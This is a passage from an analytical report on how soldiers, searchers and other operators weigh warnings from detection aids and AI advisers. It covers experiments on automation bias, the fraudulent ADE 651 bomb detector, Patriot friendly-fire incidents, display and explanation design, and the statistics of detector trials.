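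The levels in the middle rows are uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high (14% for cadets and 23% for the public). The contrasts between rows are more informative. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, but hardly distinguished between an AI and a person. So the experiment found no algorithm aversion in the strict sense among cadets. The public paid almost no attention to how well the adviser had been tested.

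The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The earlier figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those where its advice was correct.

One likely reason is that the cadets were better at the task. Guessing between two kinds of aircraft gives 50% correct answers, so the public, at 52%, had hardly learned to tell them apart. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in nationality and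 in the year they took part, and the cadets were all volunteers from one course.

The numbers do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, although the last row of the table seems to show that both groups rejected correct advice very often. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but its 516 cadet rounds almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice at all (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% is about 519). About half of that advice, in about 258 rounds, should have been correct. The analysis counts 229 rounds as rejections of correct advice. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, although they got 77% right in practice.

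More likely, in most of the 229 cases the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The 44.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how often cadets reject good advice. Even a count limited to real disagreements would not separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Labels on a video

The Australian Army funded a simulation that was closer to a soldier's view of a scene. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each. Each participant played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, and the gunner could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. The rules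 allowed shooting only after the gunner had positively identified hostile intent.

The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision.

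Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same research by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. The researchers had also told the participants that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them.

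But confidence does not guarantee accuracy. Dobos and colleagues report a statistical model of the decisions, not the raw success rates. If it is an ordinary logistic model, its coefficients for the sharper videos imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, yet labels made no detectable difference. In the other series, the same calculation gives more than 90% correct decisions with either object, so labels could have prevented few mistakes.

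The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because its estimates for the labels are imprecise. It also didn't test how trainees would respond to a system they had learned to trust. They saw an unfamiliar label for a few seconds, after a warning that it might be wrong, and had no record of how often such labels were right. Searchers who get an unexplained flag from a new system are in a similar position, although they usually have longer to look.

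### A bomb detector that could not detect bombs

Iraqi police at checkpoints trusted the ADE 651, a bomb detector that did not work. It was a handgrip with a swivelling aerial and no power source. The aerial was supposed to point towards explosives, but small movements of the holder's hand made it turn, as with a dowsing rod. Rod Nordland reported in *The New York Times* in November 2009 that Iraq had bought more than 1,500 of the devices, at $16,500 to $60,000 each.

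By then, American officers had said publicly that the device did not work, and the Sandia laboratories had tested several similar devices and found that none did better than chance. Major General Jehad al-Jabiri, who ran the Iraqi interior ministry's bomb-disposal directorate, rejected the American tests and offered to test the device in front of Nordland. He placed a grenade and a machine pistol in plain view in his office. The aerial pointed to them each time a policeman held the device, but not when Nordland did. The general told Nordland that he needed more training.

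The demonstration could not have exposed the fraud, because the policeman already knew where the weapons were. A blind test, in which the operator does not know which of several places contains the target, would have exposed it. The general's explanation for Nordland's failure also made the claim that the device worked almost impossible to refute, because any failure became the user's fault. The instructions, which required the operator to be rested and have a steady pulse, had a similar effect.

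Daily use taught the police little about whether the ADE 651 worked. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, an officer who waves every car through will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, with or without a detector. When the aerial pointed at a harmless car, the search found nothing, but genuine detectors also give many false alarms, so an empty search didn't show that the device was useless. A bomb that gets through a checkpoint should count most as evidence, but the police who missed it may never learn which car it was in. The bombers who killed about 155 people in central Baghdad in October 2009 had probably taken their explosives through at least one checkpoint with an ADE 651.

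Corruption helped to keep the device in use. Al-Jabiri later went to prison over bribes connected with the purchases. Officials who had approved them would have had to admit to a costly and deadly mistake if they had tested the device honestly. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, but the ban did not remove those already at the checkpoints. A British court sent the seller, James McCormick, to prison in 2013. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi did not order the security forces to stop using such detectors until July 2016, after a bombing in Baghdad's Karrada district killed around 300 people.

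Officers at checkpoints had orders to use the device and may have had nothing better, so some may have kept using it despite their doubts. Automation bias is therefore too simple an explanation for all of this, because an organisation can rely on a worthless instrument whatever its users believe.

### When the handler expects an alert

A trained dog can smell explosives, but a person has to interpret its behaviour. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, tested how far a handler's expectations affect the result. Eighteen teams, whose dogs were trained to find drugs, explosives or both, searched four rooms in a church. The researchers told the handlers that red paper would mark the location of a target scent in some of the rooms. No room contained drugs or explosives, but some contained hidden food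 and toys to attract the dogs.

The handlers reported 225 alerts over 144 searches, and every alert was false. Only 21 searches ended without an alert. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced where they reported alerts more than the food and toys did.

The dogs may have responded to unconscious signals from their handlers, or the handlers may have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert. The experiment did not separate these explanations. It also contained no real targets, so it did not measure how well the teams could find them. The handlers had good reason to expect a target because the researchers had told them there was one.

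The result affects how searchers should combine evidence. Suppose an analyst flags a culvert, the handler hears about the flag, and the dog then alerts there. The alert appears to confirm the analyst's suspicion independently, but the handler's knowledge of the flag may have contributed to it, so the searcher could be counting the flag twice. The ADE 651 was the extreme case, because all its information came from the person holding it. A good dog adds information of its own, but it is hard to know how much.

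### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was attacking them. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

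The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first case found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew also had little to check the system's advice against. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, the battery lacked some of the codes for reading such signals, and equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of air traffic had not arrived. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

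Automation bias in the strict sense means following a machine despite other evidence that should have changed the decision, and this Patriot crew had very little other evidence. Their mistake was to fire without it, as their training had encouraged them to do. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who later studied Patriot operations, criticised training that drilled crews in routine procedures but did too little to teach them to judge when the system might be wrong. As with the ADE 651, there had been warnings. The US Defense Science Board wrote in 2005 that problems with identifying friendly aircraft electronically had appeared in many training exercises.

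A crew can make the same kind of mistake by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Like the Patriot crew, who accepted a false warning, they thought they were under attack and chose the interpretation that made the aircraft a threat. Fear may explain both decisions better than any general attitude to machines does.

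### Why the findings differ

The field cases became known because they ended in disaster. Investigators study a crew that fires on a friendly aircraft, but they seldom learn of one that ignores a correct warning and comes to no harm. The cases show that too much trust can kill people, but not that it is more common than too little. Researchers can count both kinds of error in an experiment, though the participants are in no danger.

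Trust also depends on what people know about a machine's record. Cadets at West Point responded to a sentence about how well the researchers had tested the adviser. The Australian trainees heard that the labels might be wrong, while Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Experience with a machine matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

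This suggests that searchers risk trusting a detector too much mainly when it stays silent. In the earlier example of a 10-kilometre route with one device, about 97% of the alarms were false, so a crew is unlikely to become too trusting of alarms. But nearly every stretch of road where the detector stays silent is safe, even if the detector is poor, and the crew sees this confirmed repeatedly along the route. None of the three experiments measured what people do when a machine fails to warn them. In the West Point study, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

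The action the machine recommends also matters. In the Israeli experiments, following the advice meant killing people, perhaps including civilians, so the cautious choice was to reject it. A searcher who follows an alarm stops and looks, which is usually the cautious choice. Reluctance to let a machine make a dangerous decision might therefore make searchers less willing to accept a machine's assessment that a road is clear, without changing how they respond to alarms. This would be a healthy kind of distrust, but nobody has tested whether the Israeli finding carries over in this way. Stopping can also be dangerous if attackers are watching the road.

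Time pressure and a heavy workload could make people trust a machine too much or too little. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and fired based on the machine's classification. A busy Husky driver may follow an alarm because there is no time to think about it, or ignore it because the convoy has to keep moving. Airport screeners, who also had little time, often dismissed true alarms on bare explosives. Pressure probably makes people more likely to choose the easiest response, which on a road depends on their orders.

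Experience with the particular machine may matter more than general military experience. Brookings cites a 2017 study which found that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed its findings. They knew the equipment better than most soldiers, but they also had a professional interest in defending it. The cadets at West Point and in Australia had much less experience than the soldiers or the drone operators, and none had worked for months with the system they were using.

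### Bomb technicians

None of these studies tested bomb technicians on advice about a device. A technician usually has more time than a Patriot crew and can often send in a robot. The decision is also different, because the technician has to determine what an object is. A program might help by naming a component in an X-ray or photograph.

A technician could easily give such advice too little weight. Bundy's participants were rather confident in their answers despite their low scores. If they treated a program's suggestion as the Australian trainees treated labels, they would keep a mistaken first impression even when the program was right. The West Point cadets did well to stick to their answers because most were correct, but technicians who did the same on Bundy's test would often have kept a wrong answer.

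Technicians could just as plausibly trust the program too much. A technician who knows that electronics is a weak point might assume the program's list of components is complete and stop looking for any it missed.

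## Which designs help people give a warning the weight it deserves?

A better display can help an operator judge an alarm even if the detector stays the same. In 2013, Quimby tested this with Gopher, an experimental MIT radar vehicle that stops when the ground differs from an earlier scan. He redesigned the screen operators use to decide whether a change is a buried object or a false alarm, then compared how well people did with the old and new versions.

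### From a strip of readings to a map

The old display arranged the radar readings by time, with the newest on the right, although the vehicle was moving forward. A round object looked like a tall ellipse, and its shape varied with the vehicle's speed. The display didn't mark the signal that had caused the vehicle to stop. That signal could be at the edge of the screen or almost halfway across, depending on how long the vehicle had taken to brake. Missing data looked the same as empty ground, so a gap in the scan appeared safe.

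The new display showed the readings on a map, with the vehicle pointing up. Triangles pointed to the signal behind the current alarm, and smaller triangles marked earlier alarms. Dark grey meant missing data. A one-metre grid and outlines of the radar and front tyres helped the operator tell someone else where to dig.

Thirty volunteers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, none of whom had worked on Gopher, judged the same 102 scenes on each display. Some used the old display first, and others started with the new one. After practising on ten examples, they classified each scene as an object or a false alarm and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

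| Share of all scenes | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Missed objects | 18.5% | 13.1% |
| False alarms | 14.9% | 17.2% |

Correct answers rose by 4.7% (3.1 percentage points) and misses fell by 29%. But false alarms also rose, so part of the fall in misses came from the volunteers being more willing to report an object. About half the scenes contained an object, so the volunteers' probability of detection (PD) rose from about 63% to 74%, while the share of harmless scenes in which they reported one rose from about 30% to 34%. Their ability to tell the two kinds of scene apart improved slightly, with d′ rising from roughly 0.9 to 1.0.

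Even with the new display, the volunteers dismissed about a quarter of the objects that Gopher had stopped for. The existing policy was to investigate every alarm, which misses none of these objects but saves no digging. Gopher's developers wanted fewer needless investigations without missing many objects. By dismissing only the scenes they were most confident were false alarms, some volunteers could have found about 95% of the objects while investigating about half the false alarms.

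Quimby also concluded that the volunteers judged their own accuracy better with the new display. For each person, he added up the confidence ratings for correct answers, subtracted those for wrong answers and divided by the total. The average score rose from 0.377 to 0.462. But this score also rises when people get more answers right. Volunteers who were equally confident in every answer would have scored about 0.33 with the old display and 0.39 with the new one, so most of the increase came from more correct answers rather than better self-judgement.

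The experiment compared two complete displays, so it can't show which change helped. The volunteers liked the triangles, and 25 of the 30 preferred the new display. The volunteers worked indoors on an iPad with no time limit. Quimby thought operators might do worse if most scenes were false alarms, as they would be on a road.

### Voting on an alarm

Two experts who had helped design and test Gopher took the same test. Among the 32 participants, they ranked 5th and 20th with the old display and 10th and 11th with the new one.

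Quimby then used the volunteers' answers to simulate committees. Each member's confidence counted as positive for "object" and negative for "false alarm", and the committee investigated if the sum exceeded a threshold. For example, votes of +6, −2 and −3 add up to +1. With a threshold of zero, the committee would investigate, although two members thought the alarm was false.

At detection rates of 90% or more, large committees did about as well as the best individuals. A typical large committee could find over 98% of the objects while investigating half the false alarms. In this range, even a committee of the 15 weakest volunteers did better than the experts. Voting partly cancels out errors when people misjudge different scenes, but not when a scene misleads nearly everyone.

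The comparison probably overstates the committees' performance a little, because their thresholds were chosen on the same scenes used to measure it. There were also only about 51 objects, so a committee that missed 5% of objects in the long run would still find all 51 about 7% of the time. Two experts are too few to show that training experts is a poor investment, although Quimby suggests that a system for combining several people's judgements might be a better use of resources.

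No road crew has 15 spare operators, but people elsewhere could vote on the image while the vehicle waits. The volunteers took only four or five seconds per scene. They also worked alone, which may matter. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw a panel of AI advisers agree changed their answers more often than people who saw the panel split, and sometimes relied too much on the consensus. Committee members who could see one another's votes might be similarly swayed, and their errors would no longer be independent.

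### Showing what each sensor found

A design can make people follow a machine more often without helping them notice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a stricter definition of success, in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

Showing people the signal behind an alarm should help them give the alarm the weight it deserves, because they can compare the signal with the ground. However, looking takes time, and they may dismiss a real device because its signal looks harmless, as Quimby's volunteers often did.

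If an alarm combines two sensors, the display can also show what each one detected. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system gave advice that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

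Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not affect their decisions. They treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right, although in this experiment it did not indicate whether the advice was right.

Agreement between a metal detector and a radar is informative because their errors are partly independent. With the two sensors in the earlier example, alarms from both multiply the odds of a device by 81, while an alarm from only one leaves the odds unchanged. Operators may well give agreement some of the weight it deserves, but the car experiment suggests that they could overlook a conflict. Mishra and colleagues recommend showing the separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. A detector could display how often similar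 conflicts in that district turned out to involve a device.

### How sure the machine is

A graded alarm gives the searcher more information than a yes-or-no alarm. Suppose a tenth of the alarms on the 10-kilometre road in the earlier example are strong, and half the real devices trigger a strong alarm. About 15% of strong alarms and 1.7% of weak ones would then be real, compared with 3% of all alarms. The crew might still stop for both, but could send a robot to the strong ones and use a quicker check for the weak ones.

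Gopher's data suggest that such grades are possible. About a tenth of its detections had a far stronger radar return than any false alarm. But these were only a dozen or so detections, and on a road with many more false alarms, some harmless things would probably give equally strong returns.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people use confidence scores well. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the machine's confidence helped them follow its advice when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) also cites an experiment in which a confidence score helped people calibrate their trust.

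In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from a similar number. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with AI advice that was right 92.5% of the time. Showing a similarity score beside the advice did not improve their accuracy. When participants had to request the score, they did so for 12.6% of the pairs, apparently mostly when they doubted the advice. They rejected correct advice more often on these pairs, but these pairs may also have been harder.

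The type of number may explain the difference. The software labelled any pair with a similarity score above 60% a match, so a score of 65% did not mean a 65% chance that the faces matched. A raw radar score has the same problem, especially when the soil changes. A searcher needs to know how often alarms with that score have been real on similar ground, and the developers need enough excavation results to calculate this.

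### Reasons a searcher can check

Explanations can help people judge a machine's advice, or just make them more likely to accept it. In the car experiment, explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more. Following the advice more raises accuracy when the machine is right more often than people are on their own, but it does little to help them spot the machine's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

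Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how advice changes how much evidence people require. They gave 290 people word puzzles in which a theme was present or absent. Some people had no help, some saw an AI recommendation with or without an explanation, and some could explore the AI's evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to call a theme present than those without help, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation caused no clear shift.

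For a searcher, needing less evidence to say "device" may be an improvement, since a miss is usually much worse than a needless stop. But a display could change this standard without anyone deciding to. People who explored the evidence themselves took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. An extra 20 seconds for each of the 30 false alarms on the earlier road would add only ten minutes to five hours of stops, but at a busy checkpoint it would be a serious delay.

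Studies that measure only trust can make explanations look better than they are. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians to choose which casualty to treat first, then to rate a simulated decision-maker that made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. People trusted it more when it agreed with them. The paper concludes that explanations reinforce trust in a machine that people already agree with. But the difference in trust between people with and without explanations could easily be chance, and so could the supposedly larger effect of explanations when the machine agreed. The cases had no right answers, so the study could not test whether people trusted the machine when they should have. Similarly, in the Israeli experiments, detail about the basis for a strike reduced soldiers' preference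 for human sources, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

Explanations seem most useful when people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which whether people could check an explanation was a better predictor of how they relied on advice than whether they received one. For example, "Soil disturbed beside the north end of the culvert in Monday's drone image" gives a searcher a place to look and a date to compare with that of the last patrol. "Pattern consistent with recent digging" sounds like a reason but contains nothing the searcher can check.

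The explanation given with a warning also has to suit the user's task. Simkute (2024) found in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their work, and proposed matching explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. A driver at the front of a convoy may have time for only an arrow and a date, while a bomb technician behind cover could examine an image and compare it with past cases.

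There is little direct evidence from bomb disposal. Witheridge, Clewley and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, reviewed ways to draw out experts' judgement in settings such as bomb disposal. They hoped to use the results to specify an explainable AI system for trainees, but had not yet tested one. *From transparency to trust* (2026) describes a doctoral project on explaining object detection with infrared and colour cameras for defence. A planned experiment would test whether explanations support justified trust or lead to over-reliance when the system's reliability changes.

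Naming the source of a warning and giving its record may matter more than a long explanation. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people followed face-matching software more when told that it was highly accurate, although its accuracy never changed. A stated record can therefore increase reliance even when it is false. If a detector found 95% of targets on a dry test lane, quoting that figure on wet clay could cause the over-reliance that the record is meant to prevent. A label with only the word "AI" gives people much less information. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much.

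### Judging before seeing the flag

People who see a machine's answer first may start from it and adjust too little. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that this kind of automation bias was weak or absent in most of the studies that tested experts on their own work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an exception, a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists rated images beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of images when the suggestion was correct, but on only 45.5% when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish the system's credibility.

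Asking people to record their own judgement first might protect them from misleading advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers who chose how to respond to classroom problems. When the AI's advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had answered before seeing it. When the advice was good, their odds were about 18% lower, which could be chance or a real harm. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment also recorded an answer before seeing advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether the order helped.

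Kokje and colleagues tested a version in which 86 people first matched the faces without AI advice, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answers. The table compares this with showing the advice from the start.

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
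| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same error as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice reduced both kinds of error in response to that advice, but nobody received a warning when the person and the AI made the same mistake. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the AI correctly contradicted people's first answers, they still kept those answers about 41% of the time.

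This approach would suit a technician examining an X-ray or photograph from a safe distance. The technician could list the components, then compare the list with the software's. A second technician would still be useful, since the first technician and the software can make the same mistake.

This design suits a moving vehicle less well, because the crew needs to know about an alarm before it reaches the spot. The system should sound the alarm at once, but the operator could judge the radar image before seeing the software's confidence and reasons. Waiting for the crew to ask for advice would be worse, because a crew that saw nothing suspicious on the road would have little reason to ask. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people who could request the AI's answer did so for only 26.5% of the pairs.

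Disagreeing with the machine should also be as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If drivers can accept a "clear" message with one button but have to fill in a form to question it, they will probably accept too many when they are tired.

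### Letting crews adjust the threshold

The best threshold for stopping depends partly on things a designer can't know, such as how dangerous it is to stop on a given day. If attackers are watching the road and stopping becomes five times as dangerous, a crew that would normally stop for a 0.1% chance of a device should stop only above about 0.5%. The crew may know about the added danger before headquarters does.

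Quimby treats the threshold as a policy decision. With his committees, lowering the detection rate from over 98% to about 90% would have cut the share of false alarms investigated from 50% to just under 40%. On a route with 30 false alarms, that would mean about three fewer stops, but at least eight more of every hundred devices that had set off the detector would stay in the ground.

Researchers do not appear to have tested how well crews choose such thresholds for themselves. A tired crew might gradually turn down the sensitivity of a detector that keeps interrupting it. MINEHOUND teams have a safeguard against this, since their radar must respond to every buried test mine. A road crew could have a similar rule that lets it make the detector more sensitive but lets only a commander change the minimum sensitivity. The system should record each change, because a crew's alarm history is hard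 to interpret if the settings are unknown.

### Reporting what was in the ground

Crews can learn from each investigation how far to trust their detector, but only if they hear the result. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Repeated good experiences with the AI made them rely on it more.

When only 3% of alarms are real, one crew's first 50 alarms are too few to judge a detector by. A record of 1,000 alarms pooled across crews would usually give an estimate between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to use. But crews should pool results only from similar ground, and should date them, because both the soil and the devices may change.

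The results can also improve the software, provided they record what was actually in the ground. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* warns that doctors who correct an AI's labels may be swayed by its confident mistakes. Training the AI on those labels would then reinforce the mistakes. Similarly, if a crew dismisses an alarm because the software rated it weak, the system shouldn't record the spot as harmless.

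A team can find out how often dismissed alarms are real only by investigating some of them. HALO's deminers dig up everything the radar dismisses, which few road crews could do. A crew could instead check a random sample of dismissed spots. If 300 sampled spots all prove harmless, the share of devices among all dismissed spots is probably below 1%. Sampling still takes time and exposes the team to danger, and it doesn't cover devices that never caused an alarm.

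Recording why people overrode the system also helps. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends logging each disagreement so that hospitals can audit it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a judgement after seeing the AI's. Some had noticed something they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. If crews gave their reasons too, their instructors could tell whether a display was helping people to look again or just reassuring them.

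### One culvert, two flags

Suppose the radar has raised an alarm near a culvert, and the crew investigates whenever the chance of a device is above 2%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) With a bare flag, the crew sees a red square over the culvert on its map and knows only that about 3% of the system's alarms are real.

The full version marks a half-metre patch on the left shoulder and shows its radar image. It adds: "Changed between Monday's scan and yesterday's. No other source. Of the last 400 similar alarms in this district, 20 were devices." That record gives a starting chance of 5% that the alarm is a device. Two devices in 40 alarms would give the same percentage, but it would be much less certain.

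| What the crew sees | Bare flag | Full flag |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed ground | 1.6%: drive on | 2.7%: investigate |
| Slumped road edge near the culvert | 3%: investigate | 0.5%: mark the spot and drive on |

In the first row, the undisturbed ground roughly halves the odds, as in the earlier example of a searcher who sees nothing suspicious. The local record keeps the chance above 2% with the full flag.

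In the second row, rain has made part of the road edge slump. With the bare flag, the crew can't tell whether the slump caused the alarm, so the chance stays at 3%. The full flag shows that the slump lies exactly under the marked patch. As in the earlier example of a harmless cause, this divides the odds by ten, so the chance falls from 5% to 0.5%.

The date could also change the decision. If another team dug up the marked patch this morning and found nothing, a crew that can see the alarm is from yesterday can disregard it unless there are fresh signs of digging. A crew with the bare flag might stop the convoy to search the patch again. A crew with a much lower threshold, such as 0.1%, would investigate in all four cases in the table, but the full flag would still show it where to look.

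## How should a system be tested and brought into service?

The crew at the culvert could judge its alarm because somebody had kept a count of what lay under 400 earlier alarms. A new system has no such record, so the first evidence about it has to come from a trial. Gasser (2024), a consultant who has long worked on demining technology, warns in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* that trials of AI can become little more than publicity, staged in carefully prepared scenarios. Gasser wants researchers and clearance organisations to agree on what counts as success, and independent specialists in both explosives and AI to scrutinise the trials.

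### Laying out a trial

A trial should cover several stretches of the kind of ground the crews will search, because even neighbouring stretches can differ. In one of the 200-metre lanes that Talbott and colleagues laid out in Australia, the radar did about as badly on one 50-metre stretch as in the experiment's worst lane, but better on the stretches either side. Testers should also leave the local scrap and vegetation in place as far as they can. Gasser and Thomas (2000) point out in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems* that this is difficult, because burying a target usually disturbs the plants that make real mines hard to find.

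Talbott's team buried each type of target at two or three depths and on the left, centre and right of the lane. If all the hardest targets had been on the left, a weak panel on that side of the radar would have looked like a difference between targets.

A computer should choose the target positions at random, and nobody who accompanies the crew should know them. The dog handlers who expected a scent at a piece of red paper show how easily such knowledge can affect a result. Freshly filled holes can also reveal where the targets are, so testers can leave the targets in the ground for months, as Talbott's team did in Canada, and dig and refill some holes without putting anything in them.

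Trial participants should be ordinary members of the crews who will use the system. The manufacturer's engineer made one mistake among 78 objects with the AN/PSS-14. That result shows the detector's capability, but soldiers may perform differently with it. Many metal detectors signal a target by changing pitch, and Gasser and Thomas note that people's ability to hear a small change in pitch varies more than tenfold. They also expect deminers to behave differently on ground they know is safe. No trial can fully solve this problem, and Gasser and Thomas doubt that it would be ethical to tell deminers the ground was mined.

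### Scoring the crew and the machine

Testers need separate scores for the crew without the software, the software without a crew, and both together. The table shows an invented result.

| | Devices found out of 100 | False alarms or needless stops per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 80 | 2 |
| Software alone | 90 | 30 |
| Crew with software | 86 | 6 |

With the software, this crew finds six more devices but makes four more needless stops per kilometre. The crew must also have dismissed at least four devices that the software had marked. A better display or a rule about which alarms to investigate might fix that, but a better algorithm would not necessarily do so. A commander who saw only the software's score of 90 would expect too much, and one who saw only the combined score would not know what to improve.

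Each crew should search one set of lanes with the software and a different set without it, and half the crews should start with the software. Otherwise, crews could do better on their second search because they remember where the targets were or have had more practice.

Talbott's targets lay five metres apart, which is an efficient way to test a radar. But a crew that met a target every five metres would soon learn to take every alarm seriously, so the combined test also needs a long route with very few targets.

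### How many targets a safety claim needs

If a system's true probability of detection (PD) is *p* and the targets in a trial are independent, its chance of finding all *n* targets is *p* to the power *n*. To claim a PD of at least 99.6% with 95% confidence when a system finds every target, testers need enough targets that a system with a PD of exactly 99.6% would have less than a 5% chance of finding them all. That takes 748 targets, because 0.996 to the power 748 is just under 0.05.

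| PD to be shown with 95% confidence | Targets needed with no misses | Targets needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 |

A system needs a true probability of detection (PD) well above 99.6% to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true PD of 99.9% would find all 748 targets only 47% of the time. It would pass a trial with 1,185 targets and one allowed miss 67% of the time.

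The 748 targets must also be independent. Driving over the same 75 targets ten times does not provide 750 independent tests, because whatever hides a target on the first pass will probably hide it on the next. At Talbott's spacing, 748 separate targets would need nearly four kilometres of lane. Even then, the result would be an average across device types. If a system found every example of four types of device but only 98% of a fifth, its PD over equal numbers of each would still be 99.6%. To make the claim for each type, testers would need 748 targets of each.

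Gasser and Thomas set a stricter standard, requiring confidence as high as the probability of detection (PD). They calculated that meeting it would take 1,378 targets without a miss, which they called completely unrealistic. A team that finds all five mines in a test has shown a PD of 99.6% with less than 2% confidence.

Records from minefield clearance can provide larger samples than trials can. HALO had 845 finds in Cambodia with no reported miss by the radar. If these finds were independent, they are enough to support a claim that the radar responds to at least 99.6% of such items once the metal detector has found them, which requires 748 finds without a miss.

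Gasser and Thomas also proposed getting more information from each target by measuring how far its signal stands out from the background. Two detectors may both find all 60 targets, one easily and the other only just. The second detector is more likely to miss a mine when the soil is slightly worse or the operator is tired.

### Where the figure of 99.6% came from

The 99.6% figure comes from the first UN standards for humanitarian mine clearance. According to Mansfield's *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)* (2001), a conference in Copenhagen proposed such standards in July 1996, and the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) issued them in March 1997. The *Meeting Report* (1999) of the Standing Committee of Experts on Mine Clearance quotes the rule: "the contractor must achieve at least 99.6% of the agreed standard of clearance".

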